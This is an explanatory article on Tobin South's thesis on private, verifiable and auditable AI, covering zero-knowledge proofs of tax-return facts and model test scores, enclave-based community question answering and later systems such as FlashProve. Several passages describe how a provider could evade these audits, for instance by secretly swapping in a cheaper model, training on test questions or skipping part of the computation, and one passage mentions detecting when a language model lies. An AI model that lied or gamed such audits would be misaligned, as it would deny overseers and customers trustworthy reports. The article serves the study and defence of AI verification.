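# Tobin South's research on private, verifiable and auditable AI systems

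## What South set out to do, and a first example: proving facts from a tax return

Companies that build large AI models claim, for example, that a model reached a certain score on a test, that its training data left out pirated books, or that no employee reads what users type. Outsiders can seldom check these claims, so most people take the developer's word. Developers keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) secret because they are worth a great deal of money. The training data may hold personal or licensed material, and the users' questions belong to the users. An inspector who saw all of this could check the claims, but the inspection would expose what the developer has good reason to protect.

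Tobin South's *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the MIT Media Lab, proposes using cryptography and secure hardware to get round this, so that a developer can prove a claim without handing over the evidence. In one of South's examples, goodwill is not enough to solve the problem. A testing organisation keeps its questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them and inflate the score, and a developer keeps its model's weights secret. Running the test would mean giving the questions to the developer or the weights to the tester, so it can't go ahead unless both sides trust some third party.

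South wrote the thesis under Alex Pentland and built most of it from jointly written papers. Its opening chapter grew out of policy work. According to the MIT Media Lab's page on the *International AI Safety Report*, South led the two privacy sections of that report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, backed by 30 nations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists as an open problem how to protect the privacy of data creators, users and deployers while still governing AI, and warns that every remedy places some burden on developers. The thesis takes up part of that problem. South has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose claims these methods would test. South's website, *AI Agents + MCP + Security*, gives the joining date as December 2025. South works there on AI agents and on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools,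 and also holds a research fellowship at Stanford.

### The three properties and the two attackers

South calls a system private if it leaks no sensitive training data, model weights or user input to an attacker. Verifiability means being able to confirm, usually by technical means, that a claim about an AI system or a computation is true, such as a claim that an answer came from the model the customer paid for, or that the training data contained no pages from the *New York Times*. Auditability means being able to trace and inspect what a system did and what data it used, so that people can find errors and hold someone to account.

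Privacy and auditability conflict. An auditor would like a record of everything, but a hospital would prefer not to keep a complete record of what patients asked a medical chatbot. South relies on verifiability to ease this conflict. If a proof can show that a log is complete and accurate, fewer people need to read the log.

South distinguishes two kinds of attacker. An internal attacker runs or controls some step of the computation, such as a hosting company that wants to read users' prompts, or a service that secretly swaps in a smaller model to save money. An external attacker sees only the model's outputs, and tries to extract training data or weights by sending prompts and studying the replies. The distinction matters because a defence against one can be useless against the other. If a hospital trains a model on patient records inside a sealed machine that the cloud provider cannot look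 into, the provider learns nothing, but the model could still memorise a record and recite it to a user. To guard against that leak, South turns to differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. The systems in the thesis deal mostly with the internal attacker, and with leaks while a model is in use, which South considers less explored than leaks from training.

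The thesis leaves out much of what people usually mean by AI safety. South does not try to prevent biased outputs, hallucinations, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), and largely sets aside the poisoning of training data. South compares the scope to the encryption behind the "s" in "https", which protects the connection to a website whether or not the website is honest. A later part of the thesis does prove models' scores on tests, including tests for bias, but while such a proof can establish that a model is biased to a stated degree, it doesn't make the model fairer.

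Three tools besides cryptographic proofs come up repeatedly. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor isolated by hardware so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. Federated learning trains a model across many contributors' machines while the raw data stay on those machines.

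### How zkTax works

The simplest of South's systems does not use AI. *zkTax* (Berke, South and colleagues, 2023) lets people prove selected facts from a tax return. Its motivating case was the American custom of presidents publishing their returns, which some officials have refused to follow. If an official releases only one figure, people may suspect it is false, but releasing the whole return exposes a lot of private information. Tenants, borrowers and applicants for benefits face the same choice.

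The system needs two old cryptographic tools, a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change, and the data cannot feasibly be recovered from it. A digital signature can be produced only with the signer's secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes.

Maria, an invented taxpayer, has a return that lists wages of $84,000, charitable gifts of $3,100, tax paid of $11,200, her social security number and several dozen other entries. The tax authority stores the return as a text file, x. It computes the hash H(x), signs the hash with its secret key sk to get S = sign(sk, H(x)), and gives Maria both x and S. The authority does this only once and never needs to know how she uses them.

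Maria could now send x and S to a landlord, who could use the authority's public key to confirm that the return is genuine. But the landlord would also see everything in it. An ordinary signature can only be checked against the whole document, so if she first blacked out her social security number, the file would have a different hash and the check would fail, just as it would if she had changed $84,000 to $184,000.

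A zero-knowledge proof fills this gap. It is a proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth. Maria runs a program that takes the full return, the signature and a list of the parts she wants to hide. The program hashes the return and checks the signature against the authority's public key, pk. If the check fails, it produces no proof. If it succeeds, the program blanks out the parts on the list and outputs the redacted return, x′, together with a proof of roughly this statement:

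> There is a complete file x for which S is a valid signature under pk, and blanking out the marked parts of x gives x′.

The full return is the witness, the secret input that Maria's computer uses to calculate the proof. The landlord receives only x′, the proof and the material needed to check them, and can do so without contacting Maria or the tax authority again.

A prover can convince a checker that a calculation was done correctly without showing the values used in it. Software rewrites the program as a long list of arithmetic equations, which cryptographers call a circuit. The values from an honest run satisfy all the equations. The prover packs these values into polynomials so that one polynomial identity holds exactly when every equation does. The checker tests the identity at a single point that neither side knows, because it exists only in scrambled form. Two different polynomials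 of limited degree agree at very few points, so a false identity has almost no chance of passing. Random masking keeps the values hidden during the test. Berke and colleagues used a version of this method called Groth16, which is a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no back-and-forth between prover and checker.

Someone other than Maria and the landlord has to generate the hidden point, and anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Berke and colleagues used a public ceremony, the Perpetual Powers of Tau, in which many volunteers contribute randomness in turn. No one can recover the hidden point as long as at least one volunteer destroys their share.

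With redaction, the landlord still learns Maria's exact wages. A different circuit could keep the signature check and replace the last step with a comparison, so that the landlord learns only that her wages are at least $60,000. It could also compare two entries, for instance to show that Maria gave more than 3 per cent of her wages to charity (3 per cent of $84,000 is $2,520) without disclosing either number. Berke and colleagues proposed such proofs as extensions, but their prototype only does redaction.

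### What the prototype showed

The prototype is a public website built around the 2020 version of Form 1040, the main American income tax form. To demonstrate it, Berke and colleagues took a return that Donald Trump had filed, hid everything except the name and the taxable income, and produced a proof that anyone could check. Proving and checking both run in an ordinary web browser, which is convenient and also protects privacy, since a proving service on somebody else's server would have access to the whole return.

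The paper provides little evidence of performance. The prototype accepts a text file of up to 1,500 characters, the circuit grows with the size of the file, and the paper gives no proving times. The design works on a real form, which is a fair ambition for a prototype, but this gives little indication of how well it would work on a company's full accounts. The project later appeared as a four-page poster at a 2024 computer security conference.

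Two details of the design also reveal more than one might expect. The circuit replaces each hidden character with a blank, so when the labels on either side are visible, a reader can count the digits in the hidden figure. The general design also sends the signature S with the proof, though the prototype's output files leave it out. Anyone who has S can guess the complete return, hash the guess and check it against the signature. This is infeasible when dozens of entries are unknown, but if Maria had hidden only a nine-digit social security number, a computer could try all billion possibilities. The authority could make such guessing infeasible by adding a long random entry before signing, provided that entry always stayed hidden.

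Older schemes can also redact a signed document, but they treat each field as a separate message, so the size of the signature or the key grows with the document. Zero-knowledge proofs move that burden from the authority to the person making the proof, and they can handle comparisons as well as deletions. They still need a signature from the authority. Berke and colleagues pointed to Mexico and Estonia as countries where taxpayers already use digital signatures, but conceded that many tax authorities have no way to sign individual returns in a compatible form. Compatibility is difficult because the authority and the circuit must use the same hash function, and the prototype uses MiMC, which was chosen because it takes little computation inside a proof. The team did not test the system on users or find out whether a landlord would accept a cryptographic proof in place of a payslip.

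### From tax returns to training data

In the thesis, South replaces the tax authority with any trusted data source, meaning a body that vouches for the original data with its digital signature. The application closest to AI is proving a claim such as "less than 10% of this data is copyrighted". The signed file would be a manifest of the training data, listing the size and licence of each source. The circuit would check the signature, add up the sizes of the sources marked as copyrighted and compare the sum with the total. If the manifest listed 2 trillion words and marked 150 billion of them as copyrighted, the share would be 7.5%, and the proof would succeed without revealing the list of sources.

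This is a proposal, and it would be harder to carry out than the tax case. A manifest for a large model could run to millions of lines, compared with 1,500 characters in the tax prototype, and South acknowledges that proving large circuits takes a lot of computation. Most writing on the web is also under copyright from the moment someone writes it, and the circuit can only count labels, so the figure would depend on what the person filling in the manifest took "copyrighted" to mean.

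A more basic objection, which applies to Maria as much as to an AI company, is that a proof can be valid even if the data behind it is false. If the source signs something wrong or incomplete, everything derived from it will still pass every check. South writes that such proofs are "valid relative to that original but not necessarily reflect real-world truth". The thesis calls this the problem of the root of trust. In the final chapter, South suggests anchoring data to a recognised authority, a secure identity system or a signed statement from secure hardware.

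How serious this objection is depends on who signs the data and what they stand to gain. A tax return is a fairly good root for a claim about having enough income, because anyone who overstates their earnings to impress a landlord has to pay tax on the extra amount. It is a poor root for a claim to have little income, which is what an applicant for benefits needs to show. Nothing similar discourages false claims about training data. South allows that the signer might be a regulator, an industry consortium or the model developer itself, all of which have very different incentives. A developer that signs its own manifest can leave out an embarrassing source, and the redact-and-prove system would not reveal the omission. The system also would not show that the developer trained the model on exactly the data listed in the manifest.

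A self-signed manifest would still have some use, because it commits the developer to one account of the data on a given date. A court or regulator that later obtains the real data can check it against that account. This makes lying riskier, but until someone gets that access, the public has only the developer's word for what the data were.

### Delegating authority to AI agents

South pursues the same aim with AI agents, programs that act for a person by using websites and other software. When an agent sends a request to an airline's booking system, the airline has to determine whether the agent really acts for the customer it names, and within what limits. The thesis chapter on this problem, based on *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "log in with" buttons. The customer signs a delegation token that refers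 to separate credentials identifying the customer and the agent, and that can set limits and an expiry date. The airline can then check the agent's authority, but it still relies on the identity provider that issued the customer's credential as a root of trust. Adoption has been slow. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of delegation.

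## Proving a test result without revealing the model

Outsiders who doubt a company's published test score can rerun the test if the company offers public access to the model, but they can't tell whether the model that replies is the one the company tested. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) address this problem with the method Maria used to prove part of her tax return. Here, the secret input is the model's weights, and the program inside the proof is the model.

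South and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cheating. A provider may claim a score that none of its models achieved, or it may test one model honestly and then serve customers another. They consider the second more dangerous. It is easy to do because the provider only has to point its service at a cheaper model. They compare it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. A provider could tune a model for safety, losing some performance, publish the safety results, and then sell access to the untuned version. A proof published with the score rules out an invented score, but detecting a swap requires further proofs on the answers customers receive.

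### From a model to a package of proofs

The provider first converts the model into a circuit of arithmetic equations. Earlier tools mostly handled one kind of model each. South and colleagues used ezkl, an open-source toolkit from the company where Camuto and another co-author, Jason Morton, worked. ezkl accepts models saved in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and builds their operations from four kinds of check: running sums or products, dot products, element-by-element arithmetic, and lookups. It uses lookups for functions that are awkward to write as sums and products. A lookup confirms that an input and its output appear together in a precomputed table.

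A circuit can combine these checks to prove, for example, that 7 is the largest of 3, 7 and 5. It subtracts 6, one less than the claimed maximum, from each number, giving −3, 1 and −1. A lookup then replaces the negative numbers with zero, giving 0, 1 and 0. The circuit checks that every result is 0 or 1, so nothing in the list exceeds 7, and that at least one result is 1, so 7 is in the list. A false claim of 6 would leave a 2, and a false claim of 8 would leave only zeros. The method works only with whole numbers, so ezkl first scales and rounds the model's values.

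A set-up step then produces two keys. The provider keeps the proving key, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and publishes a verification key of a few kilobytes. Next, the provider runs the test in the ordinary way and saves a witness for each question. From the witness it calculates a proof, π, that a model whose weights have the hash H(W) turns the question x into the answer f(x). The weights stay secret, and the provider publishes the following for every question:

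> (x, f(x), π, H(W))

Anyone can now check the proofs, confirm that the hash never changes, and mark the answers against the answer key. This package is called an evaluation attestation. It does reveal the general type of model, such as whether it is a transformer, the design behind most language models.

The provider can also publish only the final score, using a second circuit that checks all the individual proofs and marks the answers. This stops a competitor from training a copycat model on the answers. But it takes more computation, each type of test needs its own circuit, and somebody has to check the marking code. It also prevents outsiders from finding problems the developer never looked for. A face-recognition model can have a good overall score and still do much worse on women and on people with darker skin, and only someone with the individual answers could discover that.

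### What the proofs cost

South and colleagues measured the computing resources needed for a single proof for eight kinds of model, using ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models.

| Model | Parameters | Equations in circuit | Time to prove | Time to check | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 62 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 KB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 626 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 16 MB |
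| Random forest | 80 | 3,627 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 276 MB |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 1,920 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| Small sequence model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (VAE decoder) | 1,065,000 | 2,016,600 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 9,398,900 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

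For the small CNN, a test of 10,000 images would take about 8.6 hours to prove and five minutes to check, which is practical for a test that a developer runs once. The language model, nanoGPT, was tiny even by the standards of 2024, at 250,000 parameters, but it needs a separate proof for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each proof took 46 minutes, so an answer of 100 tokens would take more than three days on one machine. Several machines could share the work, because the provider already knows the whole answer before it starts proving, but each would need enough memory for a 219 GB key.

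South and colleagues describe proving time as roughly proportional to the number of equations, and elsewhere hope that it will grow slowly enough to make large models commercially viable. Their results for the largest models don't support that hope. nanoGPT has 4.7 times as many equations as the VAE decoder but took almost 20 times as long to prove. The system rounds circuit sizes up to the next power of two, which makes nanoGPT's circuit eight times the size of the decoder's. This explains part of the increase in proving time but leaves a factor of more than two unexplained.

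### Proving only the private layers

In the thesis, South calls speed the method's one large flaw and describes a follow-up project with Carl-Leander Henneking that tries to avoid the problem by proving only part of the model's computation. Many companies start from a model whose weights are public and fine-tune it on their own data. Anyone can rerun the public part with less computation than the company would need to prove it, so only the private part needs a proof.

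The main example is LoRA, a popular method of fine-tuning that leaves a layer's original weights W unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer outputs Wx + BAx. The company proves that it calculated BAx correctly from its secret matrices, and the checker calculates Wx from the public weights and adds the two. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, W has about 16.8 million weights. With a typical inner width of 8, A and B have 65,536 in total, so the company has to prove 256 times fewer multiplications. The same approach works for a public model with a private final layer, such as one that sorts medical images into categories. South gives no timings for either case.

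Outsiders could reconstruct the private weights from the published inputs and outputs. South acknowledges this risk and notes that the attack gets easier with fewer private weights, which also reduce the computation needed for the proof. For LoRA, the problem looks worse than the thesis suggests. BA is a linear map, so anyone who sees x and BAx for 4,096 independent inputs can find BA by solving a system of linear equations, without training anything. Each layer of a language model receives one input per token, so proofs covering a few thousand words might be enough. The company could hide these intermediate values, but then the checker couldn't rerun the public part, and the company would have to prove that part as well.

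### Faster proofs since 2024

Researchers have since made proofs of entire models much faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports generating a proof for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters, in 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier general-purpose system on the same hardware. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed *zkGPT*, a proof system specifically for models like GPT-2. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) puts zkGPT's proving time at about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

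The largest advance for secret models came in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve. South had joined Anthropic by then but is not a listed author. According to Solberg, who built a rival system, FlashProve hides the weights and can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. On one high-end GPU, it handles about 111 tokens per second, or one 1,024-token passage about every nine seconds. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the passage.

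A multiple-choice test needs only one token of output per question, so proving the answers to 10,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one GPU. South and colleagues needed about a third of that time for 10,000 small images, using a model with fewer than 20,000 parameters. A single machine can therefore now prove a large language model's benchmark score in a day or two, which was out of reach in 2024.

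Proving every answer a company serves is still expensive. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what a fast commercial set-up takes to process the same prompt. Solberg's system, Sable, proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. The advantage over rerunning such a model is that checking a proof takes only 19 seconds on one processor core.

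The new systems, FlashProve and Sable, also remove the need to trust a public ceremony, because they build their proofs from hash functions and error-correcting codes. South and colleagues rely on the same ceremony as the tax prototype.

### Checking the answers that customers receive

An attestation covers the model on the day of the test. To detect a later swap, customers need proofs about live answers. Even a nine-second wait would be too long for most uses, so South and colleagues propose to "predict, then prove". The provider sends the answer at once, saves the witness, which takes almost no extra computation, and calculates the proof afterwards. A hospital might want a proof for every answer from an approved diagnostic model, even if the proofs arrive an hour late. For other uses, customers could challenge only a few answers, and the provider would have to prove that a model with the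 certified hash produces each of them.

Customers can catch a cheating provider by challenging it to prove a small random sample of its answers. Suppose the provider has switched to a cheaper model, and 5% of its answers are ones the certified model would not give. Each random challenge has a 95% chance of missing these answers, so the chance that 60 challenges all miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty challenges therefore catch the provider about 95% of the time, whether it has served a thousand answers or a billion. If only 1% of the answers differ, the same confidence takes 299 challenges. The provider must not be able to guess which answers will be challenged, and customers would have to pool their results, since few would pay for 60 proofs alone.

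To encourage challenges, South and colleagues suggest rewarding any user whose audit fails, meaning it exposes cheating. If users audit at random with probability p and each proof costs c, the proposed reward is c/p, which the researchers expect to cover the user's costs on average. The average return matches the cost only if p is the chance that an audit fails. Suppose a proof costs $2 and users audit 1% of answers. Using the audit rate as p gives a reward of $200. If 5% of audits fail, the average audit returns $10 and users profit. If only 0.1% fail, it returns 20 cents and users lose money. With a 5% failure rate, setting p to that rate gives a reward of $40 and an average return of $2, the cost of the proof.

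But nobody knows the failure rate in advance. It should be zero for an honest provider, so a reward for finding failures can't repay the users who audit one. Someone else has to fund routine audits, and South and colleagues suggest providers could pay where the law requires audits. Dividing by the audit rate does make sense for a fine meant to deter cheating. If a provider saves s on each swapped answer and users audit a share a of all answers, cheating becomes unprofitable once the fine exceeds s/a, assuming every swapped answer fails its audit.

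That assumption is doubtful for language models. A late proof establishes only that the provider has a model with the certified weights that could have produced the answer. South and colleagues accept this, but argue that after enough proofs on varied questions, it is reasonable to conclude that the provider is serving the certified model. The limitation hardly matters for a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, because the customer received the answer the certified model would have given. But language models usually choose each token at random from several likely ones, so a cheaper model will often produce text that the certified model could also have produced. Solberg solves this problem by deriving the random choices from a number the customer supplies, so that only one answer is correct. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices.

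Rounding can also make an honest provider seem dishonest. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose results vary slightly with the hardware and software, while most proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers. South and colleagues found that rounding can change outputs by a few per cent. They propose measuring the rounded model's score before generating any proofs, and accepting live answers within a margin of error. Measuring the rounded model works for a published score because the proof then covers the score that model achieved.

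It works less well for live text, where a tiny numerical difference can change a word. Solberg found that Sable's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model ranked a different next token as most likely than the original did at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve the figures were 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text. A provider that honestly served the original model and used the whole-number version only for proofs could therefore fail more one-token challenges than the cheat in the example above. Solberg proposes serving customers the whole-number version itself, which lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics by less than two percentage points for two newer models.

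Song objects that commercial providers won't change what they serve to suit a proof, and proposes checking random pieces of the original computation, with an allowance for rounding in each piece. This gives a looser guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale swaps, and stricter ones require more proving.

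### What auditors need beyond a score

South and colleagues concede that an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. For example, a provider could train a model on the test questions, prove its excellent score and then serve that model to everyone, and every check would pass. The researchers suggest that a regulator or company could keep a test off the internet and publish only its hash, and that users or civil liberties groups could demand new attestations on their own test sets.

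Whoever computes the proof needs both the test questions and the model's weights. A developer that keeps its weights private will therefore see even a secret test's questions the first time its model is tested, and could train its next model on them. Keeping both the questions and the weights secret requires another tool, such as a secure enclave.

Auditors also want much more than test answers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask for secure access to a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company makes safety decisions, and interviews with staff. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and findings to lapse when the system changes. A weight hash would help show when findings should lapse, because it reveals any change to the weights. It would not reveal a change to the hidden instructions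 or the filters around the model unless the proof covered those too.

How much an auditor loses by seeing only a model's answers depends on what the auditor is testing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the information each received. More queries and more computing power helped more than access to a classifier's internals when the task was to measure whether the classifier treated two groups differently. This is encouraging for attestations of bias tests, which need only the answers.

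Access to the model's internals mattered most when the simulated developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. A proof could replace that access, because it ties each answer to its question and to the certified weights, so a substituted response would fail the check. But a proof that a language model produced a reply doesn't show whether the model was lying, and seeing one of the model's hidden layers made a large difference when Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies. A developer could in principle put a lie detector inside the circuit and publish only its results, but building and testing the detector would first require access to the model's internals.

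## Secure Community Transformers: asking questions of a community's private data

Whoever computes a zero-knowledge proof has to read all the data behind it. Maria can do this in her own browser, but people who want to pool their records may not trust any one member to run the computation. In *Secure Community Transformers* (2023), South, Zyskind and colleagues proposed keeping the pooled records inside a secure enclave, which even the machine's operator cannot look into. Members could then ask a language model questions, and it would answer using everyone's records.

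The community could be a neighbourhood, the branches of a company or people who share a rare disease. It would need to pay for a server with an enclave and an encrypted database. The design uses retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant records and places them in the model's prompt before it answers. South and colleagues preferred this to training a model on the records, partly because few communities can afford it.

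### One question, from upload to answer

In the paper's example, a patient searches neighbours' detailed reviews for the best local specialist. Suppose the patient is Omar, and his neighbour Ruth has reviewed the doctor who treated her for a rare lung disease.

When the enclave starts, it generates a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can decrypt it. Ruth encrypts her review on her own computer and uploads it. The server's operator sees only scrambled text, even with full administrator rights.

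Ruth also needs evidence that the public key belongs to an enclave. A dishonest operator could generate both keys on an ordinary computer, hand out the public one and read every review. Remote attestation guards against this. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the code it loads, then signs a report that contains this hash and the enclave's public key. Ruth's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code the community agreed to run. If someone had added a line that copied every review to a file, the hashes would differ. South adds this check in the thesis; the 2023 paper does not include it in its list of six security elements.

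The enclave next removes identifying details from Ruth's review, using a language model or older redaction software, and makes only the cleaned version available for searches. It can send this version back to Ruth, who can delete it if it still identifies her. Records that members have declared open to the whole community skip this step.

Omar encrypts his question and his medical details in the same way. Inside the enclave, software turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the reviews with the closest embeddings. It puts those reviews in front of the question to form an augmented prompt. The language model generates an answer from this prompt, and the enclave returns the answer to Omar.

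| Step | Text | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Ruth's original review | Ruth and the enclave |
| Cleaning | The review without identifying details | The enclave, and Ruth if she inspects it |
| Question | Omar's question and medical details | Omar and the enclave |
| Retrieval | Cleaned reviews and open records | The enclave |
| Answering, with an outside model (2023) | The augmented prompt and the answer | The enclave and the company running the model |
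| Answering, with a confidential GPU (thesis) | The augmented prompt and the answer | The enclaves on the processor and the GPU |
| Reply | The answer, which may repeat parts of cleaned reviews | Omar |

The second row applies only if the cleaning software runs on the community's own server. If the enclave sent Ruth's review to an outside model for cleaning, the company running that model would see the original. South and colleagues therefore suggest cleaning the data with a smaller local model.

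Encryption alone would not hide which records the enclave reads. If the database encrypted each review separately, an operator who knew where Ruth's was stored could see whenever a question matched it. The design avoids this by loading whole tables into the enclave. For tables that don't fit, South and colleagues suggest oblivious RAM, a technique that disguises which records a program reads, but they leave it for future work.

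### Who controls the pool

A community can allow administrative access, which means the enclave will delete or extract raw data on request. To prevent misuse, South and colleagues propose that a committee vote on each request. Each committee member holds a share of a signing key, and the enclave acts only on requests that a majority has signed. This protects Ruth from a single rogue administrator, but a majority could still vote to extract her original review.

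In federated learning, the raw data stay with each contributor, but they shape the shared model's weights. In a Community Transformer, the data leave Ruth's machine in encrypted form, and no model trains on them. If she deletes her review, the enclave can't retrieve it for the next question, though answers that other members have already received remain. A federated model would need retraining, or some approximation to it, to remove her influence. But a Community Transformer puts everyone's records in one place, so a successful attack on the enclave could expose them all.

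### What a record of retrieved documents can show

The system looks up records for each question, so it can also log which ones it gave the model. *Transparency by Design for Large Language Models* (2023), an essay by Mahari, South and Pentland, bases an argument on this and uses "auditability" to mean the ability to identify the records behind an answer. Training leaves no such log, because developers don't track which text changed which weights.

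In the paper's example, a law firm pools its past documents after removing sensitive information. An attorney describes the document a client needs, and the system finds a similar past document and adapts it. The attorney can check the retrieved document before the model uses it. If the draft later turns out to contain an obsolete clause, the log shows which document to correct, and the correction takes effect with the next draft.

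The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act both give people the right to correct and delete their personal data. Mahari and South call a system's capacity for such changes updatability, and it varies with the kind of data. The system doesn't permanently keep what Omar sends with his question. Changing a community record may require a request to an administrator or even a vote. Only the developer can change the model's original training data, and correcting the model would then require expensive retraining.

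Deletion also makes anonymity harder to promise. To find and delete Ruth's cleaned review when she asks, the system must keep some link between her and a record that is not supposed to identify her.

Mahari and South accept that the log doesn't explain an answer, because it doesn't show how the model used the records or what it drew from its training. If the enclave supplied five reviews and the model recommended a doctor whom none of them mentioned, the log would list the same five reviews as it would for a sound recommendation. An auditor could see that the records didn't support the recommendation, but not where it came from.

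The essay argues that such errors are unlikely when the prompt contains the necessary facts, because developers tune models to rely on the prompt over memorised information, but it offers no measurements. The argument also doesn't help Omar if nobody has reviewed the right kind of specialist. The log can also be sensitive, since a list of lung specialists' reviews retrieved for Omar reveals a lot about his health. In the thesis, South lets the community decide whether to return the sources with an answer.

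### How much the 2023 paper tested

*Secure Community Transformers* describes a design but reports no measurements of its privacy or speed. In its only experiment, which was qualitative, South and colleagues told GPT-4 to remove identifying details from a review while keeping the essential information. GPT-4 removed people's names but also the name of a clinic, which may be the most useful part of the review for someone looking for a specialist.

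Removing names also offers little protection from readers who know the community. In a town of 5,000 people, mentioning a disease that affects one person in 1,000 narrows the possible authors to about five, and a mention of twin daughters could single out Ruth. South and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say further work must establish when the method protects privacy. South later warned in the thesis that redacted text can still reveal traits such as drug habits. Letting Ruth inspect the cleaned review helps, but she would have to guess what each neighbour already knows about her.

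Members can also contribute false information. A clinic's owner might post glowing reviews of the clinic. South and colleagues suggest automated filters, reputation scores and human moderators, all of which are hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. Moderators would have to read the reviews, and reputation scores would link each member's contributions. The researchers also worry that a model drawing only on one community's records could reinforce its biases and deepen its divisions from other groups. They call for ways to bring in more diverse perspectives but don't develop any.

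### Putting the language model inside the enclave

The largest gap in the 2023 design was at the answering step, because the strongest models, such as GPT-4, ran only on their developers' servers. To use one, the community had to let Omar's question and his neighbours' reviews leave the enclave in readable form. The community could run a smaller model itself, but with worse results. GPUs did not yet support enclaves, and South says this is part of why the project never reached final publication.

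NVIDIA's H100 GPU removed that obstacle. Its confidential computing mode isolates the code and data on the GPU from the server's operator, and the GPU produces its own attestation. In the thesis version of the system, the H100 creates the embeddings, searches them and runs the language model. The records and embeddings stay encrypted outside the enclaves. Omar's software can check that the hardware is genuine, that the protection is on and that the code has the expected hash before it sends a question.

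South describes the H100's speed in this mode as close to normal but gives no measurements. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the mode reduced the number of tokens an H100 processed per second by 4 to 8 per cent. It also found that running Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters in enclaves on ordinary processors lowered throughput by less than 10 per cent and lengthened response times by less than 20 per cent. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes the slowdown on GPUs to extra copying between protected and unprotected memory, and reports similar results for the newer H200. Larger batches and longer inputs reduce the relative slowdown because the GPU spends more of its time calculating. Enclaves need far less computation than proofs such as FlashProve's because users accept the chip's signature in place of a mathematical proof.

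A community must either install a model with public weights or find a developer that runs its own model in an enclave, because a confidential GPU does not by itself give access to a company's secret model. More developers now offer the second option. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Apple, Google and Meta as companies with such systems in production. TikTok released the code for its version in December 2025, according to Sun and Guzzo's talk on the project, *Private AI* (2026). In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for businesses. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the service so that independent auditors can check it for leaks, as Kerner reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026).

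OpenAI followed in November with a small trial for business customers. Faisal reported in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) that the company had set no date for a general release. OpenAI has paired the service with an automated system that looks for misuse across related conversations. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, and customers can choose to share the underlying text if they appeal. This is a commercial attempt at the balance South seeks between privacy and oversight. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for such systems, counted appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges in a 2026 talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

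These services protect a customer's questions from the provider, but a community would still have to build the rest of South's design, including the shared database, the cleaning step and the committee vote.

### How far members can trust an enclave

Recent failures have come from how providers set up enclaves and from the software inside them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a breach at a provider that had left a server in a developer mode, which bypassed the enclave's protection. At another provider, the enclave worked as intended, but attackers exploited a flaw in the software running inside it. Attestation can't reveal such a flaw because it shows which code is running, not whether the code is safe.

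Someone therefore has to read the code, and Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind several of these services. Volunteers do much of the checking, but four volunteer reviews of one service, including Miller's own, missed a weakness that could have let an insider read users' conversations. A neighbourhood group is unlikely to do better, so Ruth would in practice rely on outside experts she has never met.

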